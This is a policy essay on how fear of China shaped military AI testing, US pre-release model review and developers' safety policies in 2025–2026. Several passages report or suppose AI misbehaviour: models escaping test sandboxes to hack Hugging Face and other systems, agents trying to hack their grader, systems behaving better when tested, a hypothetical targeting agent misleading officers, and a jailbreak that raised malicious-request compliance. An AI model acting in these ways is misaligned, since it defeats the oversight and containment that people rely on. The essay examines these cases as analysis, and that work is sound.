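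They object to general benchmarks for a similar reason. An aviation regulator certifies a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, not vehicles in general. A model's score on puzzles is likewise poor evidence of whether it can pick out targets in a city. But an officer who reads that a model has a "safety case" and has passed its tests may still assume that it meets military standards.

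If that happens, the armed forces will field tools that make mistakes in combat. They will also depend on commercial models that an enemy could sabotage by planting false material in the training data. A policy meant to keep the country ahead of China would then make it easier for China to attack. Lower military standards could also weaken those for civilian systems such as power grids, because the two influence each other. The authors want public bodies to set thresholds for AI and the armed forces to keep their existing methods in the meantime.

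This argument is conceptual, and Khlaaf and Myers West don't compare the failure rates of systems approved under the old and new methods, or show that talk of a race led an official to approve a particular system. Their most worrying examples come from Gaza, where Israeli forces used AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted Arabic despite the models' known weakness in that language. Israel was fighting a war there, not racing China, so the case shows what undertested AI can do but is weak evidence of why armies use it. Starr's limits also don't apply directly to weapons, which are meant to kill, because he set them for people who might live near a power station.

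The paper also rejects work on misalignment as too speculative for a safety case. That seems too strong. A hazard analysis could include an AI agent that hides its mistakes, just as it includes a valve that sticks, although engineers would struggle to estimate how likely the agent is to do this.

### What has happened to testing

Hegseth's January strategy says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." It doesn't define "alignment", which could mean agreement among Pentagon offices rather than AI that does what people intend, but either way it puts speed first. The strategy lists testing and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, and it created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by law. In a speech reported by Air University, Hegseth said that the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks".

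The strategy's two primary criteria for buying models are how quickly the supplier can deliver its latest version and the model's "objectivity", by which Hegseth meant freedom from ideological tuning. Reliability is not a primary criterion.

The largest documented cut came earlier and affected all weapons, not just those with AI. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation independently assesses whether weapons work before troops get them. In May 2025, Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to 46. He said the office did redundant work that slowed weapons delivery, according to Military Times (2025). He also ended most of its contract support, a loss of 100 to 200 people, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*.

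The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the effects of the staff cuts at the Pentagon's testing office in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). It found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The testing office was overseeing 173 programmes in May 2025 and dropped 90 of them after Hegseth's order, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Staff told GAO that the cuts made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults. By February 2026, the testing office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons, Military Times (2026) reports.

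These numbers somewhat overstate the loss. The office dropped some of the 90 programmes because the Pentagon had cancelled them or merged them with others. The auditors also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, and the armed services still run their own tests. The audit shows that independent oversight shrank, but it doesn't identify any faulty weapon that got through as a result.

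It is also doubtful that fear of a rival caused the 2025 cut. Hegseth cited efficiency and speed, and the administration was cutting staff across the government at the time. The January 2026 strategy is better evidence that fear of a rival leads to less testing, because it gives the race as the reason to remove obstacles, including testing. A list of the tests that the Barrier Removal Board has waived would show whether the strategy changed how actual systems are tested, but no such list is public.

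### Do military buyers demand more reliability?

Soldiers want weapons that work, and some military rules are stricter than any a civilian chatbot has to meet. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, sets guidelines meant to make failures rarer and less harmful. According to Army Recognition, all American weapons need extensive testing, and senior officials must also review most autonomous ones before development and again before use.

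The June 2026 memo demands speed but also contains similar duties. It requires agencies to ensure their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it gave them 120 days to submit standard methods for testing it. The memo also replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject, whose accompanying guidance had required realistic testing of high-impact AI. Whether the change weakened the rules therefore depends on the new testing methods and on a separate governance policy due within 90 days.

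The memo also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 by early September. The existing directive has no specific testing rules for AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, so an update could help. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have published the new version.

Congress may impose more rules. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft legislation that would require ways for people to interrupt autonomous weapons, records of how the weapons chose their targets, and a database of failures and near misses. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The committee would have these weapons checked by the independent testing office, whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds that year.

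The Pentagon could speed up delivery without testing less. In a separate review, the GAO recommended bringing testers in earlier and testing repeatedly during development, partly on detailed digital copies of a weapon. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the review's 13 recommendations and partly accepted five. But this approach needs experienced testers, and the 2025 cuts left the independent testing office with fewer of them.

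Military buyers formally require more reliability than most civilian customers do. But in 2025 and 2026, demands for speed came with deadlines, a waiver board and a very large budget request, while the independent office that enforces reliability was losing staff.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Hegseth's strategy gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" to every contract for AI services. By February 2026, the Pentagon was pressing four leading AI companies to accept such terms, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

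*Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* (Shah, 2026) reports that a Pentagon spokesman replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans. If that is true, the two sides disagreed less about what the armed forces planned to do than about who could set the limits. On 4 March, the Pentagon formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which Rosen (2026), an Oxford researcher, calls unprecedented for an American firm.

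Anthropic sued, and courts have reached different conclusions. In August, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against the company (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

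Anthropic and Hegseth had different concerns about reliability. Anthropic said that AI wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and might attack the wrong people. Hegseth argued that an overly restricted model might shut down during an operation, and the appeals court found this concern reasonable. Careful testing could provide evidence on both. A contract allowing any lawful use addresses only Hegseth's concern, because it removes the restrictions without making the model more accurate.

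This case doesn't fit Khlaaf and Myers West's account very well. They blame developers for loosening military standards, and they cite an article co-written by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the arms-race arguments they criticise. Here the developer wanted a tighter limit than the military did. The developer says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. That makes its concern about autonomous weapons more believable than the many policy positions that have suited a company's finances.

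The June memo turned part of the Pentagon's position into general policy. It requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable or substantially change an AI system the armed forces rely on without the government's approval. This protects a mission if a supplier changes its mind, but it also means that a developer that discovered a dangerous flaw in its model couldn't switch the model off without that approval.

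### Unreliable or misaligned?

Most known or expected failures of military AI are cases of ordinary unreliability. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, as summarised by the Federation of American Scientists, lists causes of failure such as human error, malfunctions, lost communications, coding errors and enemy cyberattacks. A drone that mistakes an ambulance for an army truck, or a model that mistranslates an intercepted phone call, is doing its intended task badly.

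Misalignment could cause failures even when the software runs without a fault. A battle-planning agent trained to maximise the number of targets it reports destroyed might learn to count doubtful hits, or to steer officers away from information that would lead them to call off a strike. Hegseth's plan to use AI agents in battle management makes such failures more relevant than they were for earlier weapons, which had little room to choose how to pursue a goal.

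Military reviews may miss these agents because an autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that selects and attacks targets by itself. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and picks targets should also count as a weapon system. Under the current approach, a program that only recommends targets could go without the senior review, even if busy officers approve nearly everything it suggests.

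Testing for reliability helps only partly with misalignment. Thousands of trials can show how often a system misidentifies a truck, provided the trials resemble real use. They are less informative about a system that could recognise a test and behave better during it. Detecting that requires other methods, such as examining the model's internal workings or watching it closely after deployment. These methods also take time and skilled people, so a 30-day deadline for new models would limit them too.

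## Has it strengthened or weakened government checks on AI developers?

In 2026, fear of misuse led the Trump administration to set up a government review of the most capable AI models before their release. Fear of losing ground to China then helped shorten that review. Similar arguments had already changed the work of government testing institutes and slowed AI regulation by US states.

### How a hacking model produced a draft order

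Anthropic's Claude Mythos is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company did not release it to the public but gave access to the government and a small group of technology and financial companies, so that they could fix their systems before hackers had a similar model. By May 2026, officials had drafted an executive order for models of this kind. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that the draft would have let developers submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release.

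The draft imposed little on AI developers. Working from a leaked copy, the law scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) found in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that most of it directed the government to protect its own networks. Developers could choose whether to take part, and the text ruled out compulsory licences for new models.

Trump was due to sign it on 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

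In *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*, Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026) reported for Politico that Sacks, who had stepped down as the White House AI adviser in March, called the president that morning. He said that companies were already cooperating and that government reviews would slow innovation and hurt the country in its race with China. White House officials had thought he supported the order.

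The administration revived the draft within two weeks. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who worked with Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Executives at several of the largest AI companies also told the administration that it couldn't put off an order forever, because their models kept getting more powerful. Trump signed the order on 2 June, with the review cut from 90 days to 30.

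Other accounts mention more people who tried to influence the order. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) covers the final bargaining, and TechCentral.ie describes a group of "AI hawks" in the administration.

| Who | What they wanted | Reported reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters | Government testing and approval before release | Suspicion of AI and Silicon Valley | Frazier and Rozenshtein |
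| Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and other "AI hawks" | Every effort to keep the technology from China | People could abuse it | TechCentral.ie |
| Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross | Voluntary early access for the government | The administration couldn't delay a framework indefinitely | WIRED |
| OpenAI | A voluntary review | Working with the government makes deployment safer | Cai and colleagues |
| Other industry officials | 14 days instead of 90 | A long review would burden a fast-moving industry | Cai and colleagues, WIRED |
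| Sacks | No order, then a voluntary 30-day review | Delay would help China, and a voluntary scheme could become compulsory | Cai and colleagues, Axios |

Fear of misuse clearly prompted the order. The draft was a direct response to a model that could help hackers attack banks or power grids. Testing models before release wasn't a new idea, and some developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department do it, as Frazier and Rozenshtein note. The hawks' position shows that rivalry with China can also be a reason for tighter control, since officials will want to guard a model that China might steal or exploit.

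How much fear of China weakened the check is harder to judge, because China may have been the easiest to defend in public of several reasons for the delay. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* quotes a source who said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order* reports that Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, who both run companies that develop AI, spoke to Trump in the hours before the cancellation, though Musk has denied killing the order. Four people told Politico that the delay was partly because several chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony.

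Trump signed the order on 2 June, although China was no less of a rival than it had been on 21 May. According to WIRED, he signed because he thought enough of the industry would accept a 30-day review. That suggests the companies' consent mattered more than the state of the race. The argument about China seems to have gotten the companies a shorter review, but it couldn't stop the order once senior officials were worried about hacking.

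### What the order checks

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's official text, sets up the review in three steps:

1. Agencies build a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, decides which models are above the threshold. These are "covered frontier models".
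3. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom it chooses together with the government.

Most press reports say the 30 days end at public release, but in the text they end at the release to trusted partners. If those partners get the model before the public does, the public will wait longer than 30 days.

Biden's order, since revoked, required developers only to submit reports. Under the new order, officials can get access to the model itself, which is far more useful, but only if the developer agrees.

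The test covers only hacking, leaving out biological weapons and loss of control. It may still catch some models that would be dangerous if misaligned, because a system that can break into computers would also be harder to contain. But testing how well a model hacks on request doesn't show what it would do without being asked, which is the concern with misalignment. The order's section on crime also focuses on hacking, directing prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers.

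### From a voluntary review to an informal licence

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department took the much more drastic step of using export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Kahn, 2026). The ban included foreigners living in the United States, and Anthropic responded by switching the models off for everyone.

The controls lasted a little over two weeks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent that time making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). He may have meant alignment in the technical sense, or only that the model served the United States.

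On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that under government pressure it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to customers the government had vetted (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). The same day, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the voluntary programme had become compulsory in practice. The Center for American Progress, which is on the opposite side of American politics from the Foundation, reaches the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

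The written framework that the order called for was ready in August, but the White House didn't publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) obtained details from people who had attended briefings:

- It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, without clearly defining either condition.
- It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download.
- During the review, companies would limit their own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it.

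Companies reportedly also heard that they should share models as close to release as possible. That timing makes sense for misuse, since outsiders can't misuse a model before they have access to it, but less sense for loss of control, because a developer may have been running the model internally for months by then. The logs and the limits on staff access should help against both theft and a misbehaving model.

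The framework excludes open models, which leaves a large gap even in preventing misuse. Once a developer has published a model's weights, users can strip out its safeguards and nobody can recall it. The framework probably excludes these models for political and commercial reasons, because security would be a reason to test them the most carefully.

Secrecy makes the check hard to judge. The administration declined to produce key documents after a nonprofit sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. The paper proposes that research centres already working for the Pentagon assess the tests, since they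 don't depend on AI companies for money. The hacking tests may need to stay secret because a list of what they look for could guide an attacker, but the rules about who takes part don't need the same protection.

### Two institutes stop using the word "safety"

Government testing of frontier models began with the AI Safety Institutes that Britain and the United States announced in November 2023. Both institutes changed their names in 2025.

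In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department said the institute would concentrate on serious security risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The department also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office.

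In June, Lutnick renamed the American body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In his announcement, he directed it to focus on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to look for back doors in foreign AI systems. He also told it to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, which is not normally a safety tester's job. By November 2026 the body had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Officials there had recently been told to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

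The British institute gave up its work on bias but kept working on misalignment, although the new names suggest that both governments swapped work on misalignment for work on misuse. The institute tests whether models can hack or help with biological and chemical weapons. It has also studied whether they can copy themselves to other computers or hide their abilities during a test, both of which are relevant to loss of control. In July 2025, five months after the change of name, it launched the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £15 million with partners including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business.

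Concern about misuse may even have helped fund alignment work indirectly. To test a model's hacking ability, an institute needs skilled staff, computers and early access to the model, all of which it can also use to study loss of control. Ministers can defend spending on terrorism much more easily than spending on a hypothetical loss of control, though this is a guess about their motives. Annual budgets for each team would show whether alignment research grew because of the security work or only alongside it.

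The American institute has kept more of its focus on misuse and international rivalry. In September 2025, it published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The result is useful evidence about misuse, and also an argument for buying American models rather than Chinese ones.

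The American institute also lost influence to the intelligence agencies. Kahn reports that the Commerce Department wanted the institute to keep its leading role in testing, while the intelligence community wanted that role for itself. Kahn notes that the institute's experts don't necessarily have access to classified information or the most advanced knowledge of hacking. The June order then gave the decision about covered models to the NSA, which surely knows more about hacking but has no particular reason to study whether a model deceives its developer. Fear of misuse therefore seems to have moved American testing away from a body that could have examined both misuse and deception.

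US government secrecy could also weaken British checks on AI developers. The British institute needs early access to American models, and it was one of the testers that found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost as good at hacking as Mythos. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) lists as an open question whether the American framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a measure against misuse would deny early access to one of the few public bodies that also test for loss of control.

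### China as an argument against AI laws

Opponents of AI laws were citing China long before Mythos. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut those models down. Andreessen Horowitz's website attacked the bill with its warning about China. OpenAI wrote that Congress, rather than a state, should regulate frontier models because of AI's importance to national security and competitiveness.

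Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but he gave a different reason, that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were. The race argument was part of a successful campaign against the bill, but there is no clear evidence that it changed his mind. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

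The federal government applied the argument to its own rules in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) points out that the plan called for deleting references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal safety guidance. The plan also suggested that agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award funding.

Yet the same plan asked CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks, and recommended research on understanding and controlling AI systems. It evidently assumed that the country could race and test at the same time. It removed duties related to fairness and public debate, and kept or added work that could be described as security.

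In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. A tech lobbyist said that a "fractured, state-by-state system" would slow the country in its race with China, and advertisements made the same case. The House passed the ban, but the Senate dropped it. That December, Trump issued an executive order directing his advisers to work with Congress on a national framework that would override state AI laws, according to Morrison Foerster (2025).

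The order had some effect. By June 2026, the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law, and members of both parties had drafted a bill to temporarily suspend certain state laws (Pillsbury 2026). But California and New York had passed their laws on frontier models anyway. The argument has been more successful with the president than in legislatures. A few phone calls can settle a president's policy, but supporters of the argument have to persuade hundreds of legislators, who also hear from worried voters.

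The argument also treats very different laws as one obstacle. Colorado's law deals with algorithmic discrimination, so striking it down would hardly affect the risk of losing control of an AI system, and it is hard to see how it would help against China. California's SB 53 directly concerns dangerous models, but it mainly requires large companies to document and publish what they do. Someone who really wanted to save time in a race would target the most time-consuming rules, whatever their subject.

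### Does deregulation make every side less secure?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* sets out the fullest case against dropping rules for the sake of security. It calls the idea the "Regulation Sacrifice" and, for the sake of argument, accepts its goal of protecting the nation. The sacrifice makes sense, it argues, only if three things are true:

1. Moving faster produces a lead that lasts.
2. Rules slow developers down a lot.
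3. Racing ahead without safeguards leaves the country safer on balance.

It rejects all three. Its main evidence that leads don't last is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Arbel and Tokson explain how this can happen. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but kept its methods secret. The release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a similar model four months later. Anthropic has also accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' capabilities.

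Leads in some technologies do last. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where success depends on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. American AI companies have also regained some of their advantage since the gap stood at 2%, helped by having more money and computing power. Even a few months' lead can matter when a new model finds flaws in everyone's software, because it gives defenders that long to fix them.

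To argue that rules need not hold developers back, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* relies partly on an analogy with cars, where environmental standards encouraged companies such as Tesla and BYD. That change took decades, so the analogy doesn't help much with a race measured in months. China is a better comparison. In *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, Sheehan (2026) observes that China has had the world's most burdensome AI regulations for four years and largely caught up during that time. Since 2023, developers there have had to register their public chatbots and test them before release with thousands of sensitive questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable to the state.

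Those rules did make some companies wait months for permission, and they led others to give up on chatbots and turn to industrial uses. Sheehan doesn't claim that regulation helped China catch up, and China might have caught up sooner without it. The case shows that a country can regulate heavily and still compete, because talent, money and computing power matter more than regulation.

The claim that every side loses depends on how easily AI spreads. If a government lets its companies release a model without checking it, the country's enemies can misuse it too. Other governments then feel pressure to drop their own rules. Everyone faces more cyberattacks and disinformation now, easier access to biological weapons later, and eventually AGI that nobody can control. The name is a play on mutually assured destruction, the Cold War idea that any nuclear attack would destroy both sides.

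This argument is most convincing about misuse, since a criminal can use a model from any country. But it is a forecast, and the June order is evidence against its more fatalistic version. An administration that had made deregulation a matter of national security brought back a narrow check once it faced a specific danger, and officials announced no matching step by China. Governments may keep only the rules against dangers they can already see, which would leave the least protection against loss of control over AI.

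### What if the rival is less careful?

Supporters of lighter rules reply that American rules bind American companies. If those rules were heavy enough to let Chinese developers take the lead, the most powerful models would come from companies that no American tester could inspect. Attackers could still use those models against the United States, so the rules would not have made the country safer, and it would have less influence over how others build AI. Stratfor warned in June 2026 that the new limits on releases threatened to give Chinese rivals the lead both in developing models and in selling them abroad.

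Some evidence suggests that China is less careful than the United States, at least about misuse. China designed its tests mainly to keep chatbots from saying things the Party forbids, and a model that would help a hacker can still pass them. CAISI's results for DeepSeek are consistent with this, although CAISI's job includes promoting American technology.

The strength of the reply depends on how long a rule delays releases. Suppose American companies are six months ahead of Chinese ones and a review holds back each release by 90 days. Chinese models would be three months behind the best American models on sale. A 30-day review would leave a gap of five months. The gap wouldn't shrink again with every new release, because developers can train the next model while officials test the current one. Rivals who learn by copying released models would also have to wait.

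This arithmetic slightly understates how much reviews would slow companies down. Companies use the income and feedback from one model to build the next, so some of the delay would carry over. Frazier and Rozenshtein grant that a 90-day wait is a real drawback, and they doubt that CAISI has enough staff, given that companies had recently released six models in three months. They still think the security is worth the wait. The reply would be very strong against a compulsory licence that took a year, but Sacks used it against a voluntary three-month review.

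The lack of a settled review process can also cause delays. In May, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that if the government had no orderly process when a dangerous model arrived, it would improvise one under pressure and overreach. The ban on Fable came less than three weeks later, while agencies were still designing the review that the June order had called for. The ban made one of the country's best models unavailable to everyone, including American customers, for more than two weeks.

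## Have developers cut safety work because of rivals?

Developers control most of the safety margin, even when governments test models before release, because they decide how long to study a model and when to start training the next one. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause dangerous development and gave competition as one of its reasons. But later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI slowed some work without waiting for their rivals to do the same.

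### The safety work that takes time

Alignment testing means looking for aims the developer didn't intend. Testers give a model tasks in which it could cheat, deceive or resist correction, then study what it does. If a model does something seriously wrong in one task out of 10,000, a tester who runs 3,000 tasks has about a 26% chance of seeing it at least once, while customers who give the model a million tasks a day would see it about 100 times a day. Computers can run more tests quickly, but it takes longer to find what in the training caused a fault and to check that the fix hasn't just taught the model to hide the fault.

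Monitoring means watching what a model does as it works, usually with another program that can raise an alarm, and it takes computing power. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. If that applied to a whole training run that would otherwise take ten weeks, the run would take twelve on the same chips. A developer could save most of that time by monitoring only a sample of the work, but a misaligned agent could then misbehave in the rest without setting off an alarm.

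Containment keeps a model away from the internet and other people's computers during training and tests. Engineers have to check every new test environment for gaps, which is dull work and easy to rush. Containment matters most when other precautions have failed, because it keeps an unnoticed fault from doing harm outside the company.

In a staged release, a developer lets its own researchers use a model first, then the rest of its staff, then selected customers and finally the public. Each stage exposes the model to new kinds of work while the developer can still withdraw it easily. The early stages matter most for preventing loss of control, since a misaligned model that writes a company's code can do damage long before any customer uses it.

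Small cuts to several safety checks can together increase risk a lot. Suppose a serious fault has a 20% chance of getting past each of the alignment tests, the monitoring and the staff trial. If these chances are independent, the fault will get past all three about once in 125 cases. If haste raises each chance to 40%, that becomes about once in 16. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a model that can tell when people are watching may behave well in all three.

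### What the safety policies allow when a rival goes ahead

The leading developers publish policies that specify which safeguards each dangerous ability requires. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all made rivals' behaviour a consideration in theirs.

| Policy | What would have to happen | What the developer could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023 | A clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, is about to cause a global catastrophe | Loosen its restrictions, after consulting governments |
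| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, October 2024 | Another developer reaches a dangerous level of capability, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards, while acknowledging the risk and urging the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | Reconsider whether to adopt some of its own |
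| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements, after confirming that the risk has changed and saying so publicly |

Only Anthropic's 2023 policy mentions a hostile state. A year later, the company widened the exception to cover any careless developer, including American ones.

In 2024, Anthropic reasoned that its own model would add little to the total risk if a competitor had already released something just as dangerous. Google DeepMind similarly argued that some protections do society little good unless the whole industry adopts them. OpenAI also promised that any change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

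This reasoning applies much better to misuse than to misalignment. A terrorist will use whichever model has the weakest safeguards, so stronger safeguards on other models may achieve little. But each developer with a misaligned model adds its own chance of an accident. If two careless developers each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 19%. If one of them cuts its own chance to 1%, the total falls to about 11%, even if the other changes nothing. A company that thinks mainly about misuse could therefore relax a safeguard that was still greatly reducing the risk of an accident.

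Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the old policy committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't keep the risk at an acceptable level. Anthropic now prefers more flexible responses, according to Semafor. Firstpost reports that the company told Business Insider the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

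Anthropic argued in the policy, quoted by PC Gamer, that if one company paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also argued that careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". TIME also reported that the company had kept a narrower promise to delay development if its leaders both thought it was ahead in the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

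The new policy also added a requirement for regular risk reports and set out how outside reviewers should examine them. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps both, along with an appendix of "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic's announcement (2026) presented the revision as a way to reinforce what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent.

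The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no developer's safety promises are worth much. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is the clearest case of competition weakening a safety commitment, because the company itself cited competition as the reason. But dropping that promise isn't the same as cutting safety work, which Anthropic's reports and reviews could even have increased.

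In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind expanded its safety framework in one area, to cover models that might interfere with people's attempts to direct them or shut them down.

### When the tests themselves went wrong

In the summer of 2026, two of OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Hugging Face used a Chinese AI model to work out what had happened, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, without being asked to, and tried to hack into the program that was grading them.

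Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents between 30 July and 9 September, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

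Companies run cybersecurity tests like these largely because they worry about misuse and want to learn how much a model could help a hacker. The tests therefore gave misaligned models hacking tasks and a chance to do real harm. More testing for misuse can raise the risk of such accidents if the developer doesn't also improve containment. The incidents were still useful warnings. Amodei notes that nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face case and the economic damage was minimal, but that a more capable, equally misaligned swarm might have been catastrophic.

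Anthropic's published findings describe a misconfiguration and reckless conduct by the models, but they don't show that pressure to beat a rival caused either. Hurried engineers probably make more mistakes, but even careful ones will make some if they set up enough tests. Better evidence of race pressure would be a message or schedule showing that somebody skipped a containment check to meet a release date.

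### A call to slow down, with a condition about China

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for frontier developers to slow down. His first reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which could advance faster than people's ability to control it. His second was that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a misaligned swarm might do. He feared that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

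His plan has three parts:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
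3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that the other side is complying.

Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He argues that researchers can now learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

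But according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei also wrote that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He warned that if China led, its developers would run alignment risks that American companies were trying to prevent, and that even if those developers avoided them, China could dominate democracies militarily.

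This limit may leave much less time than Amodei wants. DeepSeek took about four months to follow OpenAI's first reasoning model with a similar one. If the lead is still about that long, American developers could slow down once, by about four months, before China caught up. They might gain somewhat more time, since Chinese developers who copy American models would slow down too. To gain a year or two, they would need a longer lead or an agreement with China.

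Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but Bauschard accuses him of contradicting this by assuming that a Chinese AI would obey the Chinese state. That isn't quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei names misalignment as the first danger of a Chinese lead. Bauschard's better objection is that Amodei doesn't explain which capabilities China would have to lead in, or by how much, before it could dominate anyone. Until somebody explains this, any Chinese progress could be used as a reason not to slow down.

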